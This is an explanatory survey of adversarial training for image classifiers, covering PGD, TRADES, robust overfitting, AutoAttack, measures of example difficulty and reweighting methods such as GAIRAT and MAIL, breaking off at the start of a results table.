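# Hard-to-learn examples in adversarial training: why some examples resist fitting and what this does to the features a model learns

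## Adversarial training and the examples it fits badly

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually an image classifier, more resistant to inputs altered to fool it. During training, an attack perturbs each image within a fixed limit to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. The model then learns from the perturbed image instead of the original. The approach dates from the mid-2010s, and researchers still consider it one of the most effective defences.

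Adversarial training also fits the training data very unevenly. A model learns to classify some images under attack early in training. It gets others wrong for most of the run and fits them only around the time its performance on new images starts to fall. Researchers call these late-fitted images hard examples, but disagree about what makes them hard and how a training method should handle them. Most of the evidence comes from small image datasets, mainly CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships.

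### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to one the model classifies correctly but that the model assigns to a different class. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how far the input may be from the original. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, which means that each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

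Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

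Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget. Take a single colour value that is 120 in the original image, so that it may range from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 127. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and keeps only the sign. If the sign is positive here, raising this value raises the loss, and a step of size 2 gives 129. That exceeds the limit, so the projection sets the value to 128. The same thing happens at once to all 3,072 values in the picture, and the procedure repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such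 steps, then updated the weights on the result as if it were a normal training image.

To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation, researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based attack will rarely do much better than one run of PGD, but an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist where gradients do not lead.

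Adversarial training lowered a wide residual network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network reached 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the far more complicated decision boundary that robustness can require. A standard classifier has to separate points, whereas a robust one has to separate the boxes of radius $\epsilon$ around those points. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks predicted one class for every input, although the same networks could learn the ordinary task.

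### Accuracy against robustness

The loss of clean accuracy in exchange for robust accuracy goes by the name of the accuracy-robustness trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made it explicit by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change the model's prediction.

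Reducing one part can increase the other, as the paper's toy example shows. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that gets every strip right has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within reach of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%, with or without an attack.

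Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images and does not use the label $y$. For an image that the model currently misclassifies, the consistency term favours giving the same wrong answer on both images, while the clean term pushes the model towards the right one.

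The factor $1/\lambda$ controls how heavily training weights robustness relative to clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The toy case proves that the two goals can conflict, and these results show a conflict for a particular loss and network, but neither establishes that natural images make it unavoidable. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, still treat the trade-off as an open problem and report a modified training objective that improves both accuracies over their baselines.

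### Robust overfitting

In standard training, a deep network's test error usually keeps falling slowly even after the network has fitted its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" describes a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was cut by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. The paper calls this effect robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the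 drop in robustness.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN as well as CIFAR-10. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where continued training of a published model took robust accuracy from 37.3% at its best to 14.5%. Robust overfitting also occurs with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the accuracy curve smoother but did not prevent the decline. Early stopping did work. It involves measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the model from the best epoch. None of the regularisation or augmentation methods they tried did better on its own, and only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping clearly improved on it.

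Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES under the same attack. Much of the apparent progress in training methods came from when people stopped training. Researchers still disagree about why robust accuracy declines after that epoch, and hard examples are one possible cause.

### Checking a PGD result

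All the robust accuracies so far are upper bounds, because PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice for the model being attacked. Its usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, also has a gradient that shrinks towards zero when the model puts almost all its probability on the right class. Large logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) are enough to cause this. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes no decision and makes the model no more robust, but it can reduce the gradient PGD relies on to zero. On one published defence, their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, left accuracy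 at 79.7%, although the true robust accuracy was at most 40.2%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. A test image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

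The table gives their figures for three CIFAR-10 models. The middle column comes from the original papers, which used somewhat different PGD settings.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training, Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 58.0% | 53.4% |

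These are genuine defences, but they still lose three to five points. The third model's lead over TRADES shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.3. A gain of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a new method improves robustness.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the effectiveness of tiny perturbations to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse, and training only for accuracy encourages a model to use them.

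Their definitions cover a task with two classes, $y = +1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\, g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

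A non-robust feature is a useful one that fails the second test for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with one strong input and many weak ones. Suppose the strong input has mean $y$ and each of 100 weak inputs has mean $0.2y$, all independent with variance 1, and the attacker can shift every input by up to 0.5. We can then compare two features: the strong input by itself and the average of the weak ones.

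On clean data, the average predicts the label better because averaging cancels most of the noise. Its sign is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the strong input. Under attack, the strong input's correlation with the label drops from 1 to 0.5, but its sign is still right 69.1% of the time. The average's correlation falls from 0.2 to −0.3, so its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong input is therefore a robust feature, and the average is a non-robust one. A classifier that uses the strong input instead of the average trades about 14 points of clean accuracy for nearly 70 points of robust accuracy.

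Ilyas and colleagues supported the theory by building altered datasets. Models trained on data in which only non-robust features predicted the label still did well on ordinary test images, and standard training on data restricted to robust features produced fairly robust models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) looks beyond supervised learning and disputes the conclusion that adversarial examples are real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no features of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The definitions of robust and non-robust features still hold, because they only sort features, but the claim that non-robust features account for all adversarial examples is much harder to defend.

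### The images that come last

Robust accuracy differs greatly between training images, which an average does not show. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a model misclassified them during training, one of several difficulty scores in use, and tracked robust accuracy on the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest. After the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy did not change on the easy images but began to rise on the hard ones. Robust accuracy on the test set began to fall rapidly at the same point. In standard training, test accuracy declined only marginally after the cut.

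Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had found much the same in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, using a different score, the average loss on the perturbed image over the whole run. They split the training set into ten groups by difficulty. The easiest group's loss fell first, and the hard groups' losses fell fastest late in training, as robust test error rose. The easiest images in a class closely resemble each other, while the hardest vary widely, with some ambiguous and some plainly mislabelled.

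The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because cutting the learning rate changes how the model fits every example and could make both curves turn at the same epoch. Still, the model fits these images only as it gets worse at its actual task, and the literature offers four explanations for this.

One view is that hard examples lie near the decision boundary, where attacks succeed, and so deserve more weight in training. Another is that a model can fit them only by memorising details that don't carry over to other images, so training should give them less weight or drop them. A third view is that training should keep the hard examples but make them easier to fit, with a smaller perturbation budget or a label that gives some probability to other classes. Some researchers argue that adversarial training on class labels alone misses useful features, which a second model, acting as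 a teacher, can supply.

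## How the difficulty of an example is measured

CIFAR-10 has a label for every image but no measure of how hard the image is to learn. Researchers infer difficulty from a model's behaviour on the image, using one of several scores. These scores can disagree about the same image, so a claim about hard examples means little unless we know how the researchers chose them.

### Scores from the training history

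The loss is the obvious place to start. Written out, the average loss that Liu and colleagues use is

$$\bar L(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(\theta_i, A(x,\theta_i), y\big)$$

$M$ is the number of epochs, $\theta_i$ the weights at epoch $i$, and $A(x,\theta_i)$ the image after an attack on the model as it stood at that epoch. For a clean score, $A$ leaves the image alone. They then convert the average into a percentile by comparing it with that of a random image $\tilde x$ from the same set:

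$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac12\, P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

A score of 0.9 means that the image had a higher average loss than about 90% of the set. (The numbers printed above the paper's sample images use the reverse scale, with the easiest close to 1.) The average matters because an adversarially trained network can eventually fit nearly all its training images, so final losses alone would barely distinguish an image learned in epoch 10 from one learned in epoch 190.

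Computing the percentile takes a single training run. It only ranks examples against others in the same dataset, so every dataset has a hardest tenth, even if all its images are clear and correctly labelled.

Lee and colleagues mostly use a cruder measure, the accumulated 0-1 loss, which is the number of epochs at which the model misclassifies the image. In several experiments they stop counting at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first learning-rate cut, so the score covers only the period before the model starts to fit the hard images. The count ignores the model's confidence, and ties are inevitable because 50,000 images share 91 possible values. This seems to matter little in practice. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between rankings by average loss and by average 0-1 error, and they chose the loss because it is finer-grained.

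A third score, EL2N, measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities $f(x)$ and the one-hot label $y$, which puts probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on the rest:

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - y\|_2$$

Suppose there are ten classes. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to the right class and 0.4 to a single wrong class has an error of 0.57. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten gives 0.95, and complete confidence in a wrong class gives 1.41, the maximum. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average loss but not EL2N.

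Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced EL2N in work on standard training, to approximate the size of the gradient that an example contributes to a weight update. According to Lee and colleagues, they found that high-scoring examples were hard but important for performance, except that removing some of the very highest-scoring ones improved generalization. An example with a high EL2N may therefore be either informative or unrepresentative.

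Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, take the gradient with respect to the image instead of the weights. Their method, EasyCore, ranks images by the average input-gradient norm over $N$ epochs:

$$\text{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)\big\|_2$$

One way to score an example's difficulty is to train one model, save its weights at each epoch and measure how steeply the loss changes around each image (the gradient). In a comparison of two ImageNet peacock images, the gradient falls early and stays low for the typical image but remains high for much longer for the atypical one.

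This score is directly related to how much an attack can raise the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ could raise it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. But the gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, so a decision boundary can lie within the budget even when the score is low.

### Scores for distance from the boundary

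Other researchers try to estimate how far an image is from being misclassified. A training method called GAIRAT does this by counting PGD steps. The attack starts from the clean image, and the score is the smallest number of steps after which the model misclassifies it. An image with a score of two is probably close to the decision boundary, and an image that the model misclassifies before the attack has a score of zero.

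Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, raise two objections to this count. First, it is coarse. With a limit of ten steps, an image on which PGD fools the model only at the last step gets the same score as an image on which it never does. Second, the count depends on the path the attack takes. They ran PGD on one image for 50 steps, but the loss stopped rising after the 14th and the prediction never flipped, so the image looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model on the same image in about 15 steps. They were proposing a rival measure, and one image is not enough to tell how often this happens, but the example does show that the count can be badly wrong.

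Their replacement is the probabilistic margin, the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other:

$$\text{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x)$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1, and a lower margin means a harder example. If the model assigns 0.6 to the right class and 0.4 to another, the margin is 0.2. Swapping those probabilities gives −0.2, and an image with a margin of 0 is on the decision boundary. Applying the same formula to the perturbed image gives an attacked margin. Wang and colleagues also define a difference version, $p_y(x) - p_y(x^{t})$, where $t$ is the number of PGD steps needed to flip the prediction. They describe it as independent of the attack's path, which is hard to accept because $t$ is the same step count they criticise. An image that PGD barely affects would also get as small a value as an image on the boundary. Their experiments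 mainly use the clean and attacked versions.

In a comparison of the two approaches on CIFAR-10, images that took seven steps had almost the same typical margin as images that took nine, and margins varied widely in both groups. The two scores clearly disagree, but this comparison alone doesn't show which one measures difficulty more accurately.

A probabilistic margin measures the model's confidence rather than an example's distance from the decision boundary. Rescaling the logits, which can interfere with PGD, also distorts the margin. If a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying its logits by ten raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.97 without moving the boundary. This is mostly harmless when ranking images within one model, but it makes comparing margins between models, or between early and late epochs of the same run, riskier.

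### Training with and without the example

None of these scores tests whether a model could have classified an image correctly by learning from other images. The memorisation score does. Feldman proposed it for standard training, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, use it to find atypical images:

$$\text{mem}(x_i) = \Pr_{F \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D)}\big[F(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{F \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D \setminus x_i)}\big[F(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

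The training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces the model $F$, from the full training set $D$ in the first term and from $D$ without image $i$ in the second. If 95% of models classify the image correctly when trained on it and 10% do when trained without it, the score is 0.85. Replacing $x_i$ inside the brackets with a test image gives an influence value, which is high when models get that test image right largely because image $i$ was in the training set.

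An image can have a high loss without having a high memorisation score. If models fail on it whether or not they have trained on it, its memorisation score is zero, although its average loss may be the highest in the dataset. This can easily happen in adversarial training, where a model may never fit some of the attacked images.

The main drawback of the memorisation score is the computing time it needs. An exact calculation requires a separate training run for each image left out, and several runs per image to estimate the probabilities. Adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10 took Lee and colleagues 47 hours on one graphics processor, so one run for each of the 50,000 images would take about 268 years on the same hardware. They list the memorisation score among the measures that would best match their idea of a hard example, along with a measure of whether adding an image to the training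 set raises clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. They use 0-1 loss instead because these measures are impractical.

The consistency score, or C-score, of an image is the average accuracy on that image of models trained on various subsets of the data that exclude it. Each model can help score every image left out of its subset. The C-score is related to the memorisation score but omits its first term, the accuracy of models trained on the image. It therefore measures how well other images prepare a model for this one, but not whether a model can fit it.

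### Clean and attacked inputs

A difficulty score depends as much on whether the researcher attacks the image first as on the formula. The table lists the inputs the works above use for each score.

| Score | Input | A hard example scores | Training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss percentile | Clean or attacked | High | One run |
| Accumulated 0-1 loss | Clean or attacked | High | One run |
| EL2N | Clean or attacked | High | One run, or several to average |
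| Average input-gradient norm | Clean | High | One run, with weights saved at each epoch |
| PGD steps | Attacked, starting from clean | Low | None beyond the current model |
| Probabilistic margin | Clean or attacked | Low | None beyond the current model |
| Memorisation score | Usually clean | High | Many runs |
| C-score | Usually clean | Low | Many runs |

A model might give an image of a truck a margin of 0.3 when the image is clean and −0.5 when it is attacked. The truck looks fairly easy by its clean margin and hard by its attacked margin. An image of a cat mislabeled "dog" might have a margin of −0.9 in both cases. The attacked margin alone would class both images as hard, while the clean margin would separate them.

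Liu and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the difficulty ranking of real images. An image's percentile in CIFAR-10 differed by 0.17 on average between a clean ranking and a PGD-based one, or about 8,500 places out of 50,000. The average difference between two unrelated rankings would be a third (the paper gives 0.375), so the clean and PGD-based rankings are similar but far from interchangeable. It is unclear how much of the 0.17 is noise, because the paper gives conflicting figures for repeated PGD runs, 0.086 in one comparison and under 0.02 in another. A weaker one-step attack changed the clean ranking by only 0.06. Altering the contrast of test images, without an attack, changed it by 0.32, almost as much as shuffling would.

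### Why perturbation widens the gap

Lee and colleagues use a theorem to explain why attacks make hard examples stand out more. The theorem covers two-class logistic regression, where the model gives an image of the positive class the probability $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m = w^\top x + b$ is positive when the model is right, and it equals the distance to the boundary because the theorem fixes the length of $w$ at 1. Unlike the probabilistic margin, this margin is measured before the conversion to probabilities.

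The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-(1-\sigma(m))\,x$. The theorem assumes that all inputs have nearly the same norm, so the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ alone determines which example has the larger gradient. Let the hard example have margin $d_1$ and the easy one a larger margin $d_2$, with both classified correctly, and let an attack take the same amount $s$ off each. Theorem 2 then states that

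$$\sigma(-d_1) - \sigma(-d_2) \;<\; \sigma(-(d_1-s)) - \sigma(-(d_2-s)) \qquad \text{for } 0 < s < \tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2},$$

where $\sigma(-m)$ is another way of writing $1-\sigma(m)$. The difference between the two gradients is larger under attack than without it.

Suppose a hard example has a margin of 1, an easy one has a margin of 3, and the attack lowers each margin by 0.5. Before the attack, the gradient factor is $1-\sigma(1) = 0.269$ for the hard example and $1-\sigma(3) = 0.047$ for the easy one. After the attack, the margins are 0.5 and 2.5, and the factors are 0.378 and 0.076. The gap between the factors grows from 0.222 to 0.302 because $\sigma$ is steepest at the boundary and flattens further away, so an equal shift has more effect on the example that started closer.

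The proof shows that the gap grows with attack strength until the boundary lies midway between the two attacked examples. Here that happens at $s = 2$, where the margins are −1 and 1 and the gap is 0.462. A stronger attack shrinks the gap because the hard example's factor can't exceed 1, while the easy example's factor is still rising.

The attack widens the difference between the two gradients' sizes but narrows their ratio. The hard example's gradient was 5.7 times as large as the easy one's before the attack and 5.0 times as large after, because the easy example's grew by 60% and the hard one's by 40%. The difference is probably the better comparison for training, where the gradients of different images add up in each update. But taking "hard examples become harder faster" to mean proportional growth would be a misreading of the theorem.

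To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Lee and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets $\epsilon$ of 0 (standard training), 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. After the learning-rate cut, they compared the average EL2N of the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest images, ranked by 0-1 loss. EL2N was small on the easy images and differed little between networks, but it rose substantially on the hard images as the budget grew.

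This fits the theorem but doesn't test it cleanly, because the theorem holds the weights fixed and reduces every margin by the same amount. In the experiment, each budget had its own network, and a deep network's margins need not shrink equally. Some of the rise may come from what the networks learned under stronger attacks. A second comparison is a closer test because it uses only the network trained at $\epsilon = 8$. In that network, the EL2N of clean and attacked versions differed more for hard images than for easy ones, and the difference for hard images began to grow after the learning-rate cut.

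### What the hardest images look like

Liu and colleagues describe easy and hard images of planes from CIFAR-10 and zeros from SVHN, ranked by difficulty during adversarial training. The easy images are uniform, while the hard ones are varied and sometimes ambiguous or mislabelled. A few pictures from one class of each dataset aren't enough to show how common each of these problems is.

Ramesh and colleagues also name mislabelling and atypicality as causes of a high score. They plotted CIFAR-10 images by the features in a network's second-to-last layer, reduced to two dimensions. The 10,000 easiest images sat in the middle of their class's cluster, and the 10,000 hardest lay at the edges and mixed with other classes. The separation was much less clear in an adversarially trained network.

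Xu and colleagues say that CIFAR-100 has few or no wrong labels, and that its troublesome images are rare ones that resemble another class. One picture correctly labelled "plate" looks very much like the dataset's apples, so a model that memorises it may start to mistake apples for plates. Xu and colleagues also note that atypical images are statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled images, so someone has to look at the picture to tell which it is.

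In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) call an example hard if its loss under attack is high. They argue that some hard images are correctly labelled but lie close to the decision boundary, where a one-hot target trains the model to be fully confident about a perturbed image that warrants much less confidence. As evidence that the difficulty comes from the data, they trained two networks from different random starting points and compared the loss rankings. Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.85, which means that, ties aside, the networks agreed on which of two images was harder about 92% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and they report a similar result for two different architectures. This consistency doesn't show that the hard images lie near the boundary, however, because mislabelled and rare images could rank just as consistently.

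Mislabelled, rare, ambiguous and boundary examples can all score as hard, and the mix depends on the measure. Loss on attacked examples is high for all four kinds. Clean loss tends to miss boundary examples, because the model classifies them correctly when they are unperturbed. The memorisation score is high for images whose labels a model can fit but can't infer from the other examples, whether those labels are unusual or wrong. PGD step counts and margins rank a mislabelled image as at least as critical as a boundary example, so a method that turns these measures into training weights can give mislabelled images as much weight as boundary examples, or more.

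Papers also differ in how many examples they count as hard. Lee and colleagues usually take the hardest 5,000 or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is 10% or 20% of the training set. Xu and colleagues count a CIFAR-100 image as atypical if its memorisation score exceeds 0.15, and about 40% of the training images qualify. Liu and colleagues select the 1,000 hardest images from each CIFAR-10 class, whereas ranking all the images together could draw most of the 10,000 from a few difficult classes. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about hard examples partly because they studied different images.

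## The view that hard examples deserve more weight

Plain adversarial training gives every attacked image's loss equal weight. Since about 2020, several methods have instead given more weight to the losses of images near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats this as a form of cost-sensitive learning and notes that the weights are mostly heuristic functions of some kind of margin. On CIFAR-10, these methods raise robust accuracy under PGD by several points, but some do worse than plain adversarial training under stronger attacks.

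### The case for small margins

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the method GAIRAT, bases its case on limited model capacity. Networks large enough to fit every clean CIFAR-10 training image still made errors on attacked training images after 100 epochs of adversarial training. Adding many more parameters reduced those errors only modestly, and a slightly larger perturbation budget increased them a lot. The paper argues that if a model can't correctly classify every point in the region around every image, training should give more weight to the images that shape the decision boundary.

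The paper calls images "attackable" if PGD easily changes the model's prediction and "guarded" if they resist it. In plain adversarial training, the number of guarded images jumped when the learning rate fell at epoch 30, then kept growing. The paper argues that guarded images then outweigh the few attackable ones, so the model trains mostly on images it already classifies robustly, and that this causes robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues saw similar training curves but concluded nearly the opposite, that fitting the hard images causes the overfitting.

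The GAIRAT paper argues for adding a weight even though cross-entropy already gives badly classified images larger gradients. Its reason is a "blocking effect", in which a model trained on loss-maximising images learns to prevent large losses, making the size of the loss a poorer guide to which images matter. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Lee and colleagues that attacks widen the gap between the gradients of hard and easy examples.

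Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, put the case for small margins more formally. They define an image's robust margin as the smallest lead that the correct class keeps over its closest rival under any permitted perturbation:

$$m(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big[f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The model is robust on the image exactly when $m(x) > 0$. The number of failures has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it, and they use the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1-m(x))$ instead. Only images with a robust margin below 1 contribute to this loss, and the one with the smallest margin contributes most. They conclude that training should prioritize the images with the smallest margins, because an average over all images can hide a few bad cases.

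The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An image adds to robust error if its margin is zero or less, however far below zero it is. If three images have robust margins of −3, −0.1 and 2, raising the first to −1 improves the smallest margin but corrects no errors, while raising the second by 0.2 corrects one. The image at −3 may also have the wrong label. The argument supports effort on images with margins close to zero much better than effort on the very hardest. Even for those images, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that weakening the attack on boundary examples hardly changed robustness.

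### How each method sets its weights

Yisen Wang, Difan Zou and colleagues introduced MART in 2020. It takes the consistency term from TRADES and scales it for each image:

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \text{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual loss on the attacked image $x'$ plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. KL measures the difference between the model's probabilities on the clean and attacked images. It is multiplied by $1-p_y(x)$, which is 0.1 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.8 if it gives only 0.2. The BCE term has full weight for every image.

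Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, compute the factor from the attacked image instead, as $1-p_y(x')$. This gives a larger factor to an image that looks easy until someone attacks it. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.3 on the attacked one, MART's factor is 0.2 and theirs is 0.7.

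GAIRAT weights the adversarial loss itself. It counts the PGD steps $\kappa$, out of a maximum $K$, that the attack needs to fool the current model, and sets

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ favours attackable images more strongly, and an infinitely large one restores equal weights. With $K = 10$, the formula gives these weights:

| PGD steps needed | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = −1 |
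|---|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. Take a batch of ten images with $\lambda = 0$, in which one image needs no steps, two need five and seven need ten. The rescaled weights are about 5, 2.5 and 0.0002 per image. The seven guarded images together carry less than 0.02% of the total weight, so the model effectively stops training on them. The paper also tested gentler functions, including a straight line, but the tanh version had the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The paper leaves open which function is optimal.

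GAIRAT starts by giving every image a weight of 1, typically for the first 30 of 100 epochs, because step counts mean little before the model has learned anything. After that, any image that the model misclassifies without an attack gets the maximum weight. The paper mentions the option of discarding outliers far on the wrong side of the boundary but doesn't use it, so mislabelled images have as much influence as any in the dataset.

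MAIL, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the step count with the probabilistic margin (PM), usually measured on the attacked image:

$$\omega = \text{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\text{PM} - \beta)\big)$$

The settings of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ strongly affect which images MAIL emphasizes. MAIL-AT, which applies the weights to plain adversarial training, uses $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$. Before rescaling, an image with a margin of −0.8 gets a weight of 0.95, an image exactly on the boundary gets 0.007, and an image at 0.8 gets close to 0. So although Wang and colleagues motivate MAIL by closeness to the boundary, this version mostly trains on images that the model gets confidently wrong under attack. MAIL-TRADES uses $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, which gives the same three images more even weights of 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. It weights only the consistency term, not the ordinary loss on clean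 images.

### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

In the original experiments, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with GAIRAT reached 57.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.0% for plain adversarial training, each at its best epoch. Clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. Under a stronger PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starts, GAIRAT still led by 55.6% to 51.3%.

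Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the model's logits by ten while computing the perturbation, then tested the perturbed image on the unaltered model. This change lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.8% to 43.9%. It weakened the attack against a plain adversarially trained model, whose accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Under the most damaging attack tried on each model, GAIRAT was less robust. Running PGD for 200 smaller steps had barely affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of adding more steps would have missed this weakness.

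Wang and colleagues compared the main methods under four attacks. The table gives their average results over five runs with a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. It omits a self-adjusting version of PGD, which is already part of AutoAttack. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack maximises the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, rather than the cross-entropy.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
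|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
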